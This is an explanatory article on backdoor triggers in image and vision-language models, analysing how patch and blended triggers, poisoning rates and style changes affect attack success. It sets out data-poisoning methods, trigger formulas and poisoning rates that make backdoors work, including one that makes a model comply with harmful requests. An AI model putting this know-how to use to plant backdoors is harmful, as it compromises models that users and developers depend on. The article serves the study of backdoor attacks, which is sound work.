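# Reliability of visible backdoor triggers in image models when image style changes

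## How a patch can control an image model

An image model is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, a caption or an answer to a question about it. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. The trigger can be as plain as a small coloured square. On pictures without the trigger, the model behaves almost as it would without the backdoor. Researchers mostly study backdoors by planting them in their own models and counting how often the trigger works, usually on pictures that look much like the training pictures. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether the trigger still works when the image style changes, for instance from photographs to paintings.

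To plant a backdoor in an image model, an attacker needs some control over its training. This differs from the better-known adversarial example, which adds a small distortion to an image to exploit an error that an honestly trained model already makes. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who can only slip altered examples into the training data from those who run the whole training and hand over a finished model. Both situations are realistic. In an industry survey that the paper cites, 48.1% of participants used weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from third parties.

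### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary sign detector on the originals and the altered copies.

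Training adjusts the weights to reduce one total, the loss, which adds up how far the model's answers lie from the given labels. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the loss on a poisoned training set as two sums:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x'), y')

The first sum runs over clean pictures x with their true labels y, and the second over triggered pictures x' with the attacker's label y'. The training procedure treats both alike. For example, the model is trained on a stop sign labelled "stop" and on the same picture with a yellow square added, labelled "speed limit". A model that ignores the square must get one of the two wrong, so it can lower both sums by learning to recognise stop signs and to output "speed limit" instead when the square is present. This rule is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. However, the loss does not require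 the model to rely on the square alone, so the model can also use any other cue that helps fit the poisoned examples.

The backdoored detector labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, a gap that a customer checking the model would hardly notice. However, accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger can still work when it is real paper instead of pasted pixels, but not how often it does.

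The backdoor worked even more reliably in their simpler experiment on greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the model gave triggered digits a label other than the attacker's at most 0.09% of the time, for every pair of true and false digits tested. Gu and colleagues had first checked that this corner is always dark in unaltered images, so the bright pixel never occurred by chance and always stood against the same black background, which photographs rarely provide.

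### Patch triggers and blended triggers

A patch trigger is a small visible block of pixels pasted over part of an image. In symbols:

x' = x(1 − m) + t·m

Here x is the original picture, x' the triggered one and t the pattern. The mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern therefore replaces the original picture inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) use this form in their experiments on image style in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*.

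A blended trigger is a faint pattern mixed into every pixel. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise, into photographs of faces by the formula

x' = (1 − a)x + a·t

where a, a number between 0 and 1, sets the opacity. Take a pixel of brightness 200 and a pattern whose value at that point is 50. A patch turns the pixel into 50. A blend with a = 0.2 turns it into 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, which a viewer may not notice.

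Chen and colleagues also combined patches with blending, mixing a pattern into the picture at partial opacity but only inside a mask. In their formula, a patch is a pattern applied at full opacity inside a small mask, and a blended trigger is one applied at low opacity over the whole picture.

### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean performance

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions of three measures, the minimum needed to judge a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen output, so 50 such examples in a training set of 1,000 make a rate of 5%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean performance is how well the model does its normal task on images without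 the trigger. For a classifier this means accuracy, and for a captioning model it is often CIDEr, a score for how closely the captions match human-written ones.

Dunnett and colleagues instead divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, so the 5% above becomes 5.3%, and a half-poisoned training set has a rate of 100% rather than 50%.

Four hypothetical models show why a single number is not enough. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of object, the attacker wants the model to answer "banana", and a model trained without a backdoor is 91% accurate.

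| Model | Poisoning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 10% | Answers "banana" to every picture |
| B | 5% | 4% | 91% | Ignores the patch |
| C | 5% | 96% | 90% | Has a working backdoor |
| D | 50% | 96% | 90% | Has a working backdoor |

Model A has the highest ASR, but nobody would use it. Models B and C are nearly the same if judged only by clean accuracy. C and D differ only in the poisoning rate, but that difference is large in practice because the attacker had to supply half of the training data for D.

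Real results also depend heavily on the poisoning rate. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in models that describe pictures and answer questions about them, includes tests of a 30-by-30-pixel noise patch on LLaVA-1.5. Across five attacker's goals, the ASR ranged from 0% to 32.3% at a poisoning rate of about 1%, and from 65.4% to 99.7% at about 5%. Accuracy on questions about images fell only from about 75% to 74%, and the CIDEr score from about 126 to 121.5. One goal was to make the model say "banana" when the correct word was "car", and a backdoored model asked what had stopped at an intersection answered that a banana had.

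Even the 32.3% figure overstates the patch's effect. It is the share of harmful requests the model complied with when the picture had the patch, but the same model complied with 26.1% without it, so the patch added about six percentage points. At the 5% rate, compliance was 99.7% with the patch and 0.3% without it, which shows a real backdoor. To avoid crediting a trigger with an effect it didn't cause, Chen and colleagues counted how often a wrong trigger produced the attacker's label.

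Poisoning rates do not carry over well from one set-up to another. In face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues, about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 (less than 0.01%) gave an ASR above 90%. This may be partly because their data set contained only aligned faces, so a trigger such as a pair of glasses appeared in very similar surroundings each time.

### The models that receive the patch

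Most early backdoor experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. Because the same filter is applied at every position, one that responds to a yellow square will respond wherever the square appears. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. When Gu and colleagues examined their networks, they found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer of the digit model. The sign detector had no such filters in its first layer, but three groups of units in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

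*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, directly to pictures. A vision transformer cuts the picture into equal squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called an image token. The paper calls these squares "patches", but they are different from patch triggers. In a step called self-attention, every token can draw on every other token from the first layer on, so the model's interpretation of one corner can depend on the rest of the picture.

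CLIP is a pair of such encoders, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Given N pictures and their N texts, CLIP learns to score the N true pairings above the N² − N false ones. It can sort pictures into categories without further training. The user writes out the category names, and CLIP picks the one whose encoding is closest to the picture's.

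Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model and output free text. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, built the open models that Liang and colleagues later used as their main victim. These models are small and old by today's standards. Their image encoder is a version of CLIP with 14-pixel tokens. Both the encoder and the language model are frozen, so their weights don't change during training. Training mainly changes the connection between them, which consists of a resampler that condenses the image tokens and cross-attention layers through which the language model uses the result. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents this arrangement, a frozen language model with learned visual adapters, as a general template.

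Instruction tuning trains a model further on triples of a picture, an instruction and the desired response. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues tuned their models this way on pictures, mixing poisoned triples with clean ones. They changed only the layers that connect vision to language, so the backdoor had to form from the information about the patch that CLIP's encoder already provided.

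How much a frozen encoder limits a patch seems to depend on the attack's goal. In *BackdoorVLM*, with 5% poisoning, the patch made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in over 99% of cases whether or not the encoder was frozen. For a more visual goal, making the model respond as if every triggered picture were the Mona Lisa, the ASR was 59.5% with the encoder frozen and 98.4% when the whole model was trainable.

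### How little of the picture a patch fills

In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, a 16 × 16 patch covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5%.

A vision transformer divides an image into N = HW/P² tokens, where H and W are the image's height and width and P is the side length of a token, all in pixels. A 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel tokens therefore has 224 × 224 / 14² = 256 tokens, in a 16 × 16 grid. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels is slightly wider than a token, and in about 87% of possible positions it overlaps two columns and two rows, touching 4 tokens, or 1.6% of the total. In the other positions it touches 6 tokens or, rarely, 9.

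Those 4 tokens also contain context, meaning everything in the triggered image other than the trigger. Together they span 784 pixels, and the patch fills 256 of them, about a third. The other two thirds show whatever surrounds the patch, so the context mixes with the trigger as soon as the model forms its tokens.

A blended trigger reaches all 256 tokens. At an opacity of 0.2, it makes up 20% of the mixture at every pixel, while the patch covers 0.5% of the picture. By this crude count, the blended trigger supplies about forty times as much of the input as the patch, even though it is less conspicuous. The *BackdoorVLM* results are consistent with this estimate. At 1% poisoning, the noise patch reached at most 32.3% on LLaVA-1.5, while a cartoon blended in at 0.2 reached between 70.2% and 97.3%.

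Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored convolutional networks and found that trigger size had more influence than the poisoning rate. In the earlier experiments they tabulate, triggers range from a single pixel to a quarter of the image and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50%, so two papers that both report on "a patch" may have tested quite different attacks.

### Where the test pictures come from

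Every ASR is an average over a set of pictures. Abbasi and colleagues define it as the probability that the model gives the attacker's output for a triggered picture drawn from the test set. The test set is usually held out from the same collection as the training pictures. Chen and colleagues, for instance, divided one collection of faces into separate parts for training, poisoning and testing. They attribute the success of one of their attacks to the poisoned and triggered pictures coming from the same distribution, since a model that fits its training data will also do well on test data from that distribution.

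An attacker who has only slipped examples into a training set cannot control which pictures the finished model receives, because those come from its users. Liang and colleagues point out that backdoor research typically assumes similar training and test data, and that this assumption breaks down for vision-language models, which handle many kinds of pictures. They planted a backdoor using pictures that an image generator had redrawn in another style, and when they tested it on ordinary photographs, the patch failed on most of them.

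## What counts as a change of image style

The experiments by Liang and colleagues can show that image style caused the patch to fail only if little else changed between the training and test pictures. A change of image style therefore needs a fairly strict definition, because several other changes can also lower the ASR.

Image style is the palette, texture, brushwork and level of detail with which a picture renders a scene. Content is what the picture shows. A photograph, a pencil sketch and an oil painting of one lighthouse can show the same tower and horizon from the same viewpoint but differ in almost every pixel. If g(c, s) stands for a picture of content c in style s, the three pictures have the same c but different s.

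A style shift is a difference in s between the pictures a model learned a backdoor from and the pictures someone uses it on. A clean test of style shift keeps the content and the trigger the same. The trigger counts as the same if its pattern, mask and opacity are the same, even if the final pixels differ. A patch at full opacity looks identical on a photograph and on a sketch, but a blended trigger looks different because it mixes with the picture underneath.

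The definition refers to the pictures from which the model learned its backdoor, which may be a small part of its training data. CLIP's 400 million internet pictures almost certainly include paintings and sketches, so a model built on CLIP can recognise a painted lighthouse even if it learned its backdoor only from photographs. Paintings would then count as a change of style, although the model had probably been trained on paintings before.

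### Where pictures in another style come from

Most image classifiers of the past decade were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built a dataset, ImageNet-R, from the kinds of images ImageNet had excluded. They searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid annotators to pick out the correct results, and had graduate students check them again. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery and tattoos.

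ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Models normally lose some accuracy on a newly collected test set, but this drop of 56 percentage points is far larger. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier study that gathered new photographs by ImageNet's own procedure and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14%. Later work traced part of that fall to biases in how the new set was built. Training on about ten times as many labelled photographs reduced the error on renditions only to 62.8%. Training on a billion Instagram pictures could help, but Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains renditions.

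ImageNet-R tests more than style because it also includes toys, sculptures and origami. A photograph of a plush lighthouse is still a photograph, but it shows a different kind of object. Under the definition above, this is a change of content, even though the label "lighthouse" stays the same.

ImageNet-Sketch is narrower. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) searched Google for black-and-white pictures using "sketch of" and each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, then removed irrelevant results by hand. They kept 50 pictures per class, adding flipped and rotated copies where they had too few. The sketches were not drawn from ImageNet's photographs, so composition can differ as well as style. For example, a photographed lighthouse may stand small against a stormy sky, while a sketched one fills a blank page. A patch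 in the corner would then lie on cloud in the photograph and on white paper in the sketch, which could account for part of any difference in ASR.

Restyling avoids this problem by starting from the same picture each time. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes an older data set, Stylized ImageNet, made by applying artistic filters to ImageNet photographs to destroy their texture. Newer work uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To restyle a photograph, the model starts from a partly noised copy and removes the noise, guided by a text prompt that names the new style. Liang and colleagues used one such model, Stable Diffusion, to make their Expressionist and Realist training pictures.

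Restyled pictures come in matched pairs, which makes them the best material for a controlled test. The pairs are imperfect because adding more noise lets the generator change the style more, but also lets it move a window or remove a boat. An experimenter can check for such changes in content by asking whether people, or a separate model, still describe both pictures the same way.

### Changes of subject and damaged pictures

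A change of subject is, in principle, the easiest case to separate from a change of style. If a model learns its backdoor from photographs of lighthouses and then receives photographs of kitchens, the content c has changed but the style s has not.

A training method can help a model cope with new styles without helping it cope with new subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs of North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the methods they tried helped much. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, training on heavily distorted copies of the pictures cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. It is therefore risky to predict how a backdoor will respond to a new style from how it responded to new subjects.

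Image corruption is a third kind of change. A common benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur or simulated weather to ordinary photographs. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) uses it to measure robustness to corruption and uses ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for what it calls renditions. A blurred photograph of a lighthouse is still a photograph, with less information, whereas a painter decides separately how to depict the tower, the grass and the sea.

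The boundary between style change and corruption is not sharp. Like corruption, a pencil sketch discards information, in this case colour, and a photo filter changes the palette by a fixed rule regardless of what the picture shows. A colour filter counts here as a mild style shift because palette is part of style, while blur and added noise count as corruption. In both cases, it matters whether the change alters the trigger. Blur usually affects the finished picture, so it softens the trigger patch along with everything else.

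### When the style is the trigger

In some attacks, the style activates the backdoor. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put eight backdoors into one ResNet-50. Four responded to a pasted patch, such as a smiley face or a clownfish, and four responded to a style applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. Each backdoor worked on at least 80% of the pictures it was meant for, and the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

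An attacker using a style trigger changes the image's style on purpose to set off the backdoor, whereas for a patch trigger, style is part of the context, and the patch may or may not still work when that context changes. We therefore can't infer from a high ASR for a wood-grain trigger whether a smiley-face patch would work on a woodcut, although the high ASR does show that a network can learn to base an output on style.

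Experiments on patches can mislead if the poisoned and clean training images differ in style. Suppose all the poisoned images are paintings with the patch, labeled "banana", and all the clean ones are photographs. The model can fit this data by associating paintings with "banana" and ignoring the patch. It will then fail to output "banana" for a photograph with the patch, and the patch will seem to have failed because the style changed. To rule this out, an experimenter should also measure how often the model outputs "banana" for paintings without the patch, since a high rate means the style has become a trigger.

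A model may also learn only part of a style. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, used a sunset look as the trigger. They found that after ordinary poisoning, a simple filter that turned pictures purplish also set off the backdoor, because the model had learned only the colour cast. Similarly, a black-and-white sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture and detail at once, so if a patch trigger fails on sketches, we cannot tell which of these the backdoor depended on.

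The word "style" can mislead because it sometimes describes the trigger rather than the image. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, compares "image trigger styles", which are black, white, red and noisy patches of 20 × 20 pixels.

### Pasting before or after restyling

The order of restyling a picture and pasting the trigger patch affects the result. A patch pasted after restyling keeps its original pixels. If the patch is pasted first, the generator redraws it along with the rest of the picture, so a yellow square may gain brushstrokes, turn ochre, blur into its surroundings or become a yellow flower.

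Only S(R(x)), which restyles the image before stamping the trigger on it, changes the style without altering the trigger. R(S(x)) restyles the trigger along with its context, so if the backdoor fails, either change could be responsible. Liang and colleagues added poisoned examples to picture sets they had already restyled, which implies S(R(x)).

In practice, the trigger patch can be added before or after the image is restyled. An attacker who edits an image file just before sending it to the model adds the patch last, whatever the image's style. If the patch is a sticker on a real object, and a user photographs the object and applies an artistic filter, the restyling comes last.

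Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measured the second order for simpler changes. They defined the ASR after a transformation T as the share of pictures T(S(x)) that still give the attacker's output. When they mirrored finished pictures from left to right, the ASR of a small corner patch on one network fell from 100% to 1.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%, so the network still recognised mirrored objects. Another attack they tested used a symmetrical trigger, which looks the same after mirroring, and its ASR stayed at about 96%. This suggests that the first attack failed because mirroring altered the trigger, not because it altered the context, although the two attacks also differed in other ways.

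Artistic restyling changes the trigger patch along with the rest of the image, so it needs a different control. An experimenter can paste the restyled patch onto the original photograph and the original patch onto the restyled image. The table shows hypothetical attack success rates (ASRs) for two models that learned their backdoors from photographs.

| Context | Patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
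| Photograph | Original | 98% | 98% |
| Painting | Original | 96% | 15% |
| Photograph | Repainted | 20% | 95% |
| Painting | Repainted | 18% | 12% |

The middle rows show that Model A fails because the patch changed and Model B fails because the context changed. The first and last rows alone don't distinguish the two models. Real models may well fall in between, for instance by tolerating either change alone but not both together.

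### When the trigger changes and the style stays the same

Model A's problem is trigger shift, a difference between the trigger used in training and the one used later. Researchers have studied it longer than style shift, and it can be severe.

Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, using a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square, always in the same corner, as the trigger. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped from 100% to below 50%. The filters in a convolutional network respond to a pattern wherever it appears, but later layers can learn where the response came from, and these networks were trained with the square in only one position. Darkening the grey pixels also made the attack fail, while brightening them made no difference. The fragility came from the uniform training examples,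 since networks trained with the trigger in varied positions kept an ASR of 100% when Li and colleagues mirrored the pictures.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, 2025) studied this one-way pattern systematically. They defined a trigger's intensity as how much it alters the picture, for instance through its opacity or size. For seven kinds of attack and four data sets, they trained a separate model at each intensity and tested every model at every intensity. The next table gives part of their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%. An ASR of about 10% means that the trigger has no effect, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the attacker's class anyway.

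| Opacity in training | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.3 | ASR at 0.4 | ASR at 0.5 | ASR at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64.8% | 95.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 43.4% | 91.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 10.4% | 14.4% | 53.8% | 91.9% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 46.5% | 100% |

A model trained on a faint patch also responds to a stronger one, but a model trained on a strong patch does not respond to faint versions. In each row, the ASR is about half (43% to 65%) when the test opacity is half the training opacity. These results would be explained by the model learning a threshold roughly midway between no patch and the training opacity. The training data contains only those two cases, so it does not determine where between them the threshold goes. Any patch stronger than the training patch would be above the threshold.

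The rule does not always hold. At a training opacity of 0.2, the model barely learned the backdoor, and even a full-strength patch reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only 25.9%. The rule can also fail when the patch changes size. On a set of face photographs, a model trained with a single patch 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 99.8% at that width but only 34.1% at 24 pixels, close to the rate in that data set when the trigger has no effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the enlarged pattern overlapped too little with the small one.

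Blended triggers are no safer from this kind of change. On CIFAR-10, a cartoon blended in at an opacity of 0.3 reached 99.9% at the same opacity and 14.4% at half of it. A blended trigger that survives a style shift tolerates new contexts, but it may still fail if something weakens the pattern itself.

Lin and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of two opacities and measured their worst ASR across all test opacities. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10%, the best model trained at a single opacity had a worst-case ASR of 10.61%, and the best mixture reached 92.77%. In the paper's abstract, the higher figure is for a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1. In the detailed results, it is for 0.7 and 0.1, and the mixture of 1.0 and 0.1 reaches only 66.98%.

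The contrast is real but depends heavily on the faintest triggers. The grid above starts at an opacity of 0.2, and a model trained at 0.3 never fell below 89% there, so the 10.61% presumably comes from fainter test patches. The averages over all test opacities are much closer, at 84.67% for the single opacity and 99.08% for the best mixture.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, go beyond changes of strength and ask whether a backdoor responds to triggers that never appeared in training. They measure the loss with the trigger generalisation gap:

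gap = max(0, ASR_A − ASR_F)

ASR_A is the success rate with the one trigger used in training, and ASR_F is the average success rate over a family of other triggers. If the training trigger works on 98% of pictures and the others work on 90% on average, the gap between them is 8 percentage points. If the others work better on average than the training trigger, the gap counts as zero. Because ASR_F is an average, the gap can be small even when a few triggers fail completely. A worst-case figure like that of Lin and colleagues would show those failures.

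Both rates in the formula come from the same clean test pictures, so the trigger varies while the image style stays fixed. A gap of 2 points on photographs gives no information about sketches. Recalculating the gap on sketches would not help much, because the gap can be small even when the backdoor has stopped working. If the training trigger worked on only 6% of sketches and the other triggers on 5%, the gap would be 1 point. Detecting a style shift requires comparing the same trigger's ASR in the training style and the new style.

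## A patch learned in one style and tested in another

Liang and colleagues report success rates only for backdoors planted with restyled training pictures and tested on ordinary photographs. They did not plant a backdoor with photographs and measure how often it worked on paintings, and the success rate could be different in that case. Their setup fits an attacker who builds and publishes a poisoned training set without seeing the user's pictures.

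Liang and colleagues presented the work in June 2025 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. An earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), reports baseline numbers that the published version shows only as curves.

### Restyled training pictures, ordinary test photographs

The training pictures came from the captioning part of MIMIC-IT, a public collection of pictures with instructions and answers. That part uses pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, so the COCO photographs in the test closely resemble the training pictures before restyling. The other test set was Flickr30K, a separate collection of captioned photographs.

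Liang and colleagues restyled the training pictures with Stable Diffusion at a medium strength of 0.5, which keeps some features of the original. For "expressionism", they prompted for vibrant colours, simplified forms and expressive brushwork. For "realism", they prompted for a cold palette, muted colours and fine detail, so a "realist" picture may not resemble an ordinary photograph.

Liang and colleagues also tried to measure how much each restyled set differed from the original. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, then compared the scores before and after restyling using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the original pictures score below some value and 80% of the restyled ones do, the gap at that value is 0.5. In the 2024 version, the realist set differed most from the original. However, this measures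 style only indirectly, because the match between picture and text can get worse when the colours change, but also when the generator removes something the text mentions. They had people and GPT-4 check that rewritten texts kept their meaning, but describe no such check for the restyled pictures.

They then poisoned 5% of each training set. The patch was a 16 × 16 square of random noise at a random position, and the attacker's chosen output was a sentence about a banana. The clean and poisoned training pictures were all in the same style, so the style itself could not become a trigger.

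Liang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the caption mentioned a banana. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, too low for most of the attacks to work, four of the six still had an ASR of about 0.7% on COCO, compared with 0% to 0.1% on Flickr30K. Some COCO photographs do show bananas, which probably explains the difference. An ASR below 1% on COCO therefore doesn't indicate a working backdoor.

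### Results for six attacks

Besides the patch and the blended trigger, Liang and colleagues tested four other attacks. LowFrequency adds a smooth change of colour and brightness, WaNet slightly warps the picture, and InputAware generates a different trigger for each picture. DualKey combines an optimised 16 × 16 patch with a particular word in the question.

The table gives the ASR of each attack on OpenFlamingo at 5% poisoning. Each column heading gives the style of the training pictures, then the test set, which is always ordinary photographs.

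| Attack | Original, COCO | Original, Flickr30K | Expressionism, COCO | Expressionism, Flickr30K | Realism, COCO | Realism, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.52% | 100.00% | 7.68% | 12.60% | 14.32% | 22.50% |
| Blended | 99.82% | 99.80% | 99.20% | 98.70% | 98.42% | 96.90% |
| LowFrequency | 90.52% | 94.60% | 51.48% | 59.20% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| WaNet | 70.22% | 81.30% | 0.84% | 0.20% | 0.86% | 0.50% |
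| InputAware | 53.20% | 48.40% | 32.70% | 7.90% | 7.50% | 8.90% |
| DualKey | 76.72% | 87.30% | 97.36% | 96.90% | 39.94% | 48.60% |

A model that had learned the patch from unrestyled pictures responded to it on almost every photograph. When the model had learned it from expressionist pictures, the patch worked on only 7.68% of COCO photographs. That is about ten times the background rate, so the backdoor had some effect, but far too little for an attacker who needs it to work on a given picture. The blended trigger's success rate fell by at most 2.9 percentage points.

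Liang and colleagues conclude that realism harms attacks more than expressionism does because it is further from the original pictures. Realism did harm LowFrequency and DualKey more, but the patch did better after realism than after expressionism on both test sets. Their measure of distance therefore does not predict how well the patch works after a style change.

Other changes to the data hardly affected the patch's ASR. Without restyling, it was as high on Flickr30K as on COCO, although the training pictures came from COCO. In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues kept the pictures unchanged and had a language model shorten or lengthen the answers in the training set. The patch's ASR stayed between 94.8% and 99.7%. The failure is therefore specific to restyling the pictures.

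DualKey is harder to interpret because half of its trigger is text, which restyling leaves unchanged. In tests of combined triggers, *BackdoorVLM* found that the text usually dominated the image. The word in the question may therefore account for much of DualKey's 97% ASR after expressionism. But the word cannot always have been enough, since the ASR fell to 40% after realism with the same word present. We cannot tell from these results whether an optimised patch would survive restyling better than a noise patch if neither had a text trigger to help it.

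The near-perfect scores without restyling also hide a difference between the patch and the blended trigger. At 5% poisoning both were close to 100%, but at lower rates the patch was much weaker:

| Poisoning rate | Patch, COCO | Blended, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.66% | 44.88% |
| 0.5% | 24.12% | 92.10% |
| 1% | 75.22% | 96.80% |
| 5% | 99.52% | 99.82% |
| 10% | 97.62% | 99.78% |

OpenFlamingo needed far fewer examples to learn the blended trigger than the patch. *BackdoorVLM* also found the blended trigger more effective on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, at about 1% poisoning and with no change of style. Across five attacker goals, the patch's ASR ranged from 0% to 37.2%, and the blended trigger's from 29.9% to 72.2%. Some of the blended trigger's advantage after restyling may therefore exist because the model learned it better to begin with. A fairer comparison would choose poisoning rates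 that give both triggers the same ASR, somewhat below 100%, and then restyle the training pictures.

### The loss in caption quality

Restyling the training pictures reduced the patch's ASR by between 78% and 92% but had a much smaller effect on the model's performance on clean images. For the model with the patch backdoor, the CIDEr score on clean COCO photographs fell from 89.07 to 82.98 after expressionism and to 82.91 after realism, a loss of about 7% in each case. On Flickr30K, it fell from 46.32 to 40.52 (13%) after expressionism and to 37.94 (18%) after realism.

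These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because OpenFlamingo could already describe photographs before tuning but had to learn the backdoor entirely from the new training set. The gain from tuning is a better comparison. Liang and colleagues report that tuning on the original pictures raised the CIDEr score on COCO from 74 to 87. Tuning on restyled pictures raised it to about 83, so roughly nine of the thirteen points carried over to photographs. Measured the same way, the patch kept 8% of its success on COCO after tuning on expressionist pictures and 14% after tuning on realist ones. The contrast is still large, so someone who checked only caption quality would see little sign that the backdoor had mostly stopped working.

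### A score for how much survives

Liang and colleagues summarise each comparison in a generalisation score, ASR-G. Let b be the ASR of the model trained on original pictures and s the ASR of the model trained on restyled ones, both measured on the same photographs. The scores in their tables follow the formula

ASR-G = min(1, 1 + (s − b) / max(s, b))

If s is smaller than b, this simplifies to s/b, the fraction of the original success that remains. If s is equal to b or larger, the score is 1. For the patch on COCO after expressionism, s is 7.68 and b is 99.52, so

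ASR-G = 1 + (7.68 − 99.52) / 99.52 = 0.08

The published paper calls s and b the success rates on the attacker's and the user's datasets. These are the training datasets, since both rates were measured on the same test photographs. The 2024 version used the same fraction without adding 1, so its scores ranged from −1 to 1. In this case, the patch scored −0.92 on that scale.

At least one attack's scores seem to be wrong. The published ASR-G for LowFrequency after expressionism is 0.73 on both test sets, but dividing by LowFrequency's own baseline gives 0.57 on COCO (51.48 / 90.52) and 0.63 on Flickr30K (59.20 / 94.60). Dividing by WaNet's baseline gives 0.73 on both, so someone probably used the wrong row.

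ASR-G is useful only alongside the success rates it is calculated from, because an attack can score high without working well. InputAware succeeded on 53.20% of COCO photographs without restyling and 32.70% after expressionism, so it scores 0.61. LowFrequency succeeded on 51.48% after expressionism and, with the correct baseline, scores 0.57. InputAware therefore ranks higher, although LowFrequency worked on about one and a half times as many photographs. An attack that worked on 2% of pictures before and after restyling would score 1, the maximum. This cap also hides improvements, such as DualKey's rise from 76.72% to 97.36%.

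A more serious problem is that b and s come from two different models. A direct test of style shift would take the model trained on expressionist pictures and measure how often the patch works on both expressionist pictures and photographs. Liang and colleagues report only the figure for photographs, 7.68%. If the patch had worked on just 10% of expressionist pictures, the model would have barely learned the backdoor, and the change of style would have lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points. Their conclusion from heat maps that the patch did work within each restyled set makes this unlikely, but they do not report how often it worked.

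### Otter and BLIP-2

Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other vision-language models. Otter has the same image encoder and language model as their version of OpenFlamingo. BLIP-2 has a larger CLIP encoder and a different language model.

The style headings seem to be swapped in the published results for the three models. The OpenFlamingo scores under "Realism" match the earlier expressionism results, and those under "Expressionism" match the realism results. For example, DualKey scored 1.00 after expressionism and 0.54 after realism in the main experiment, but the comparison of models reverses the two scores. The table below corrects the headings, assuming the swap affects all three models.

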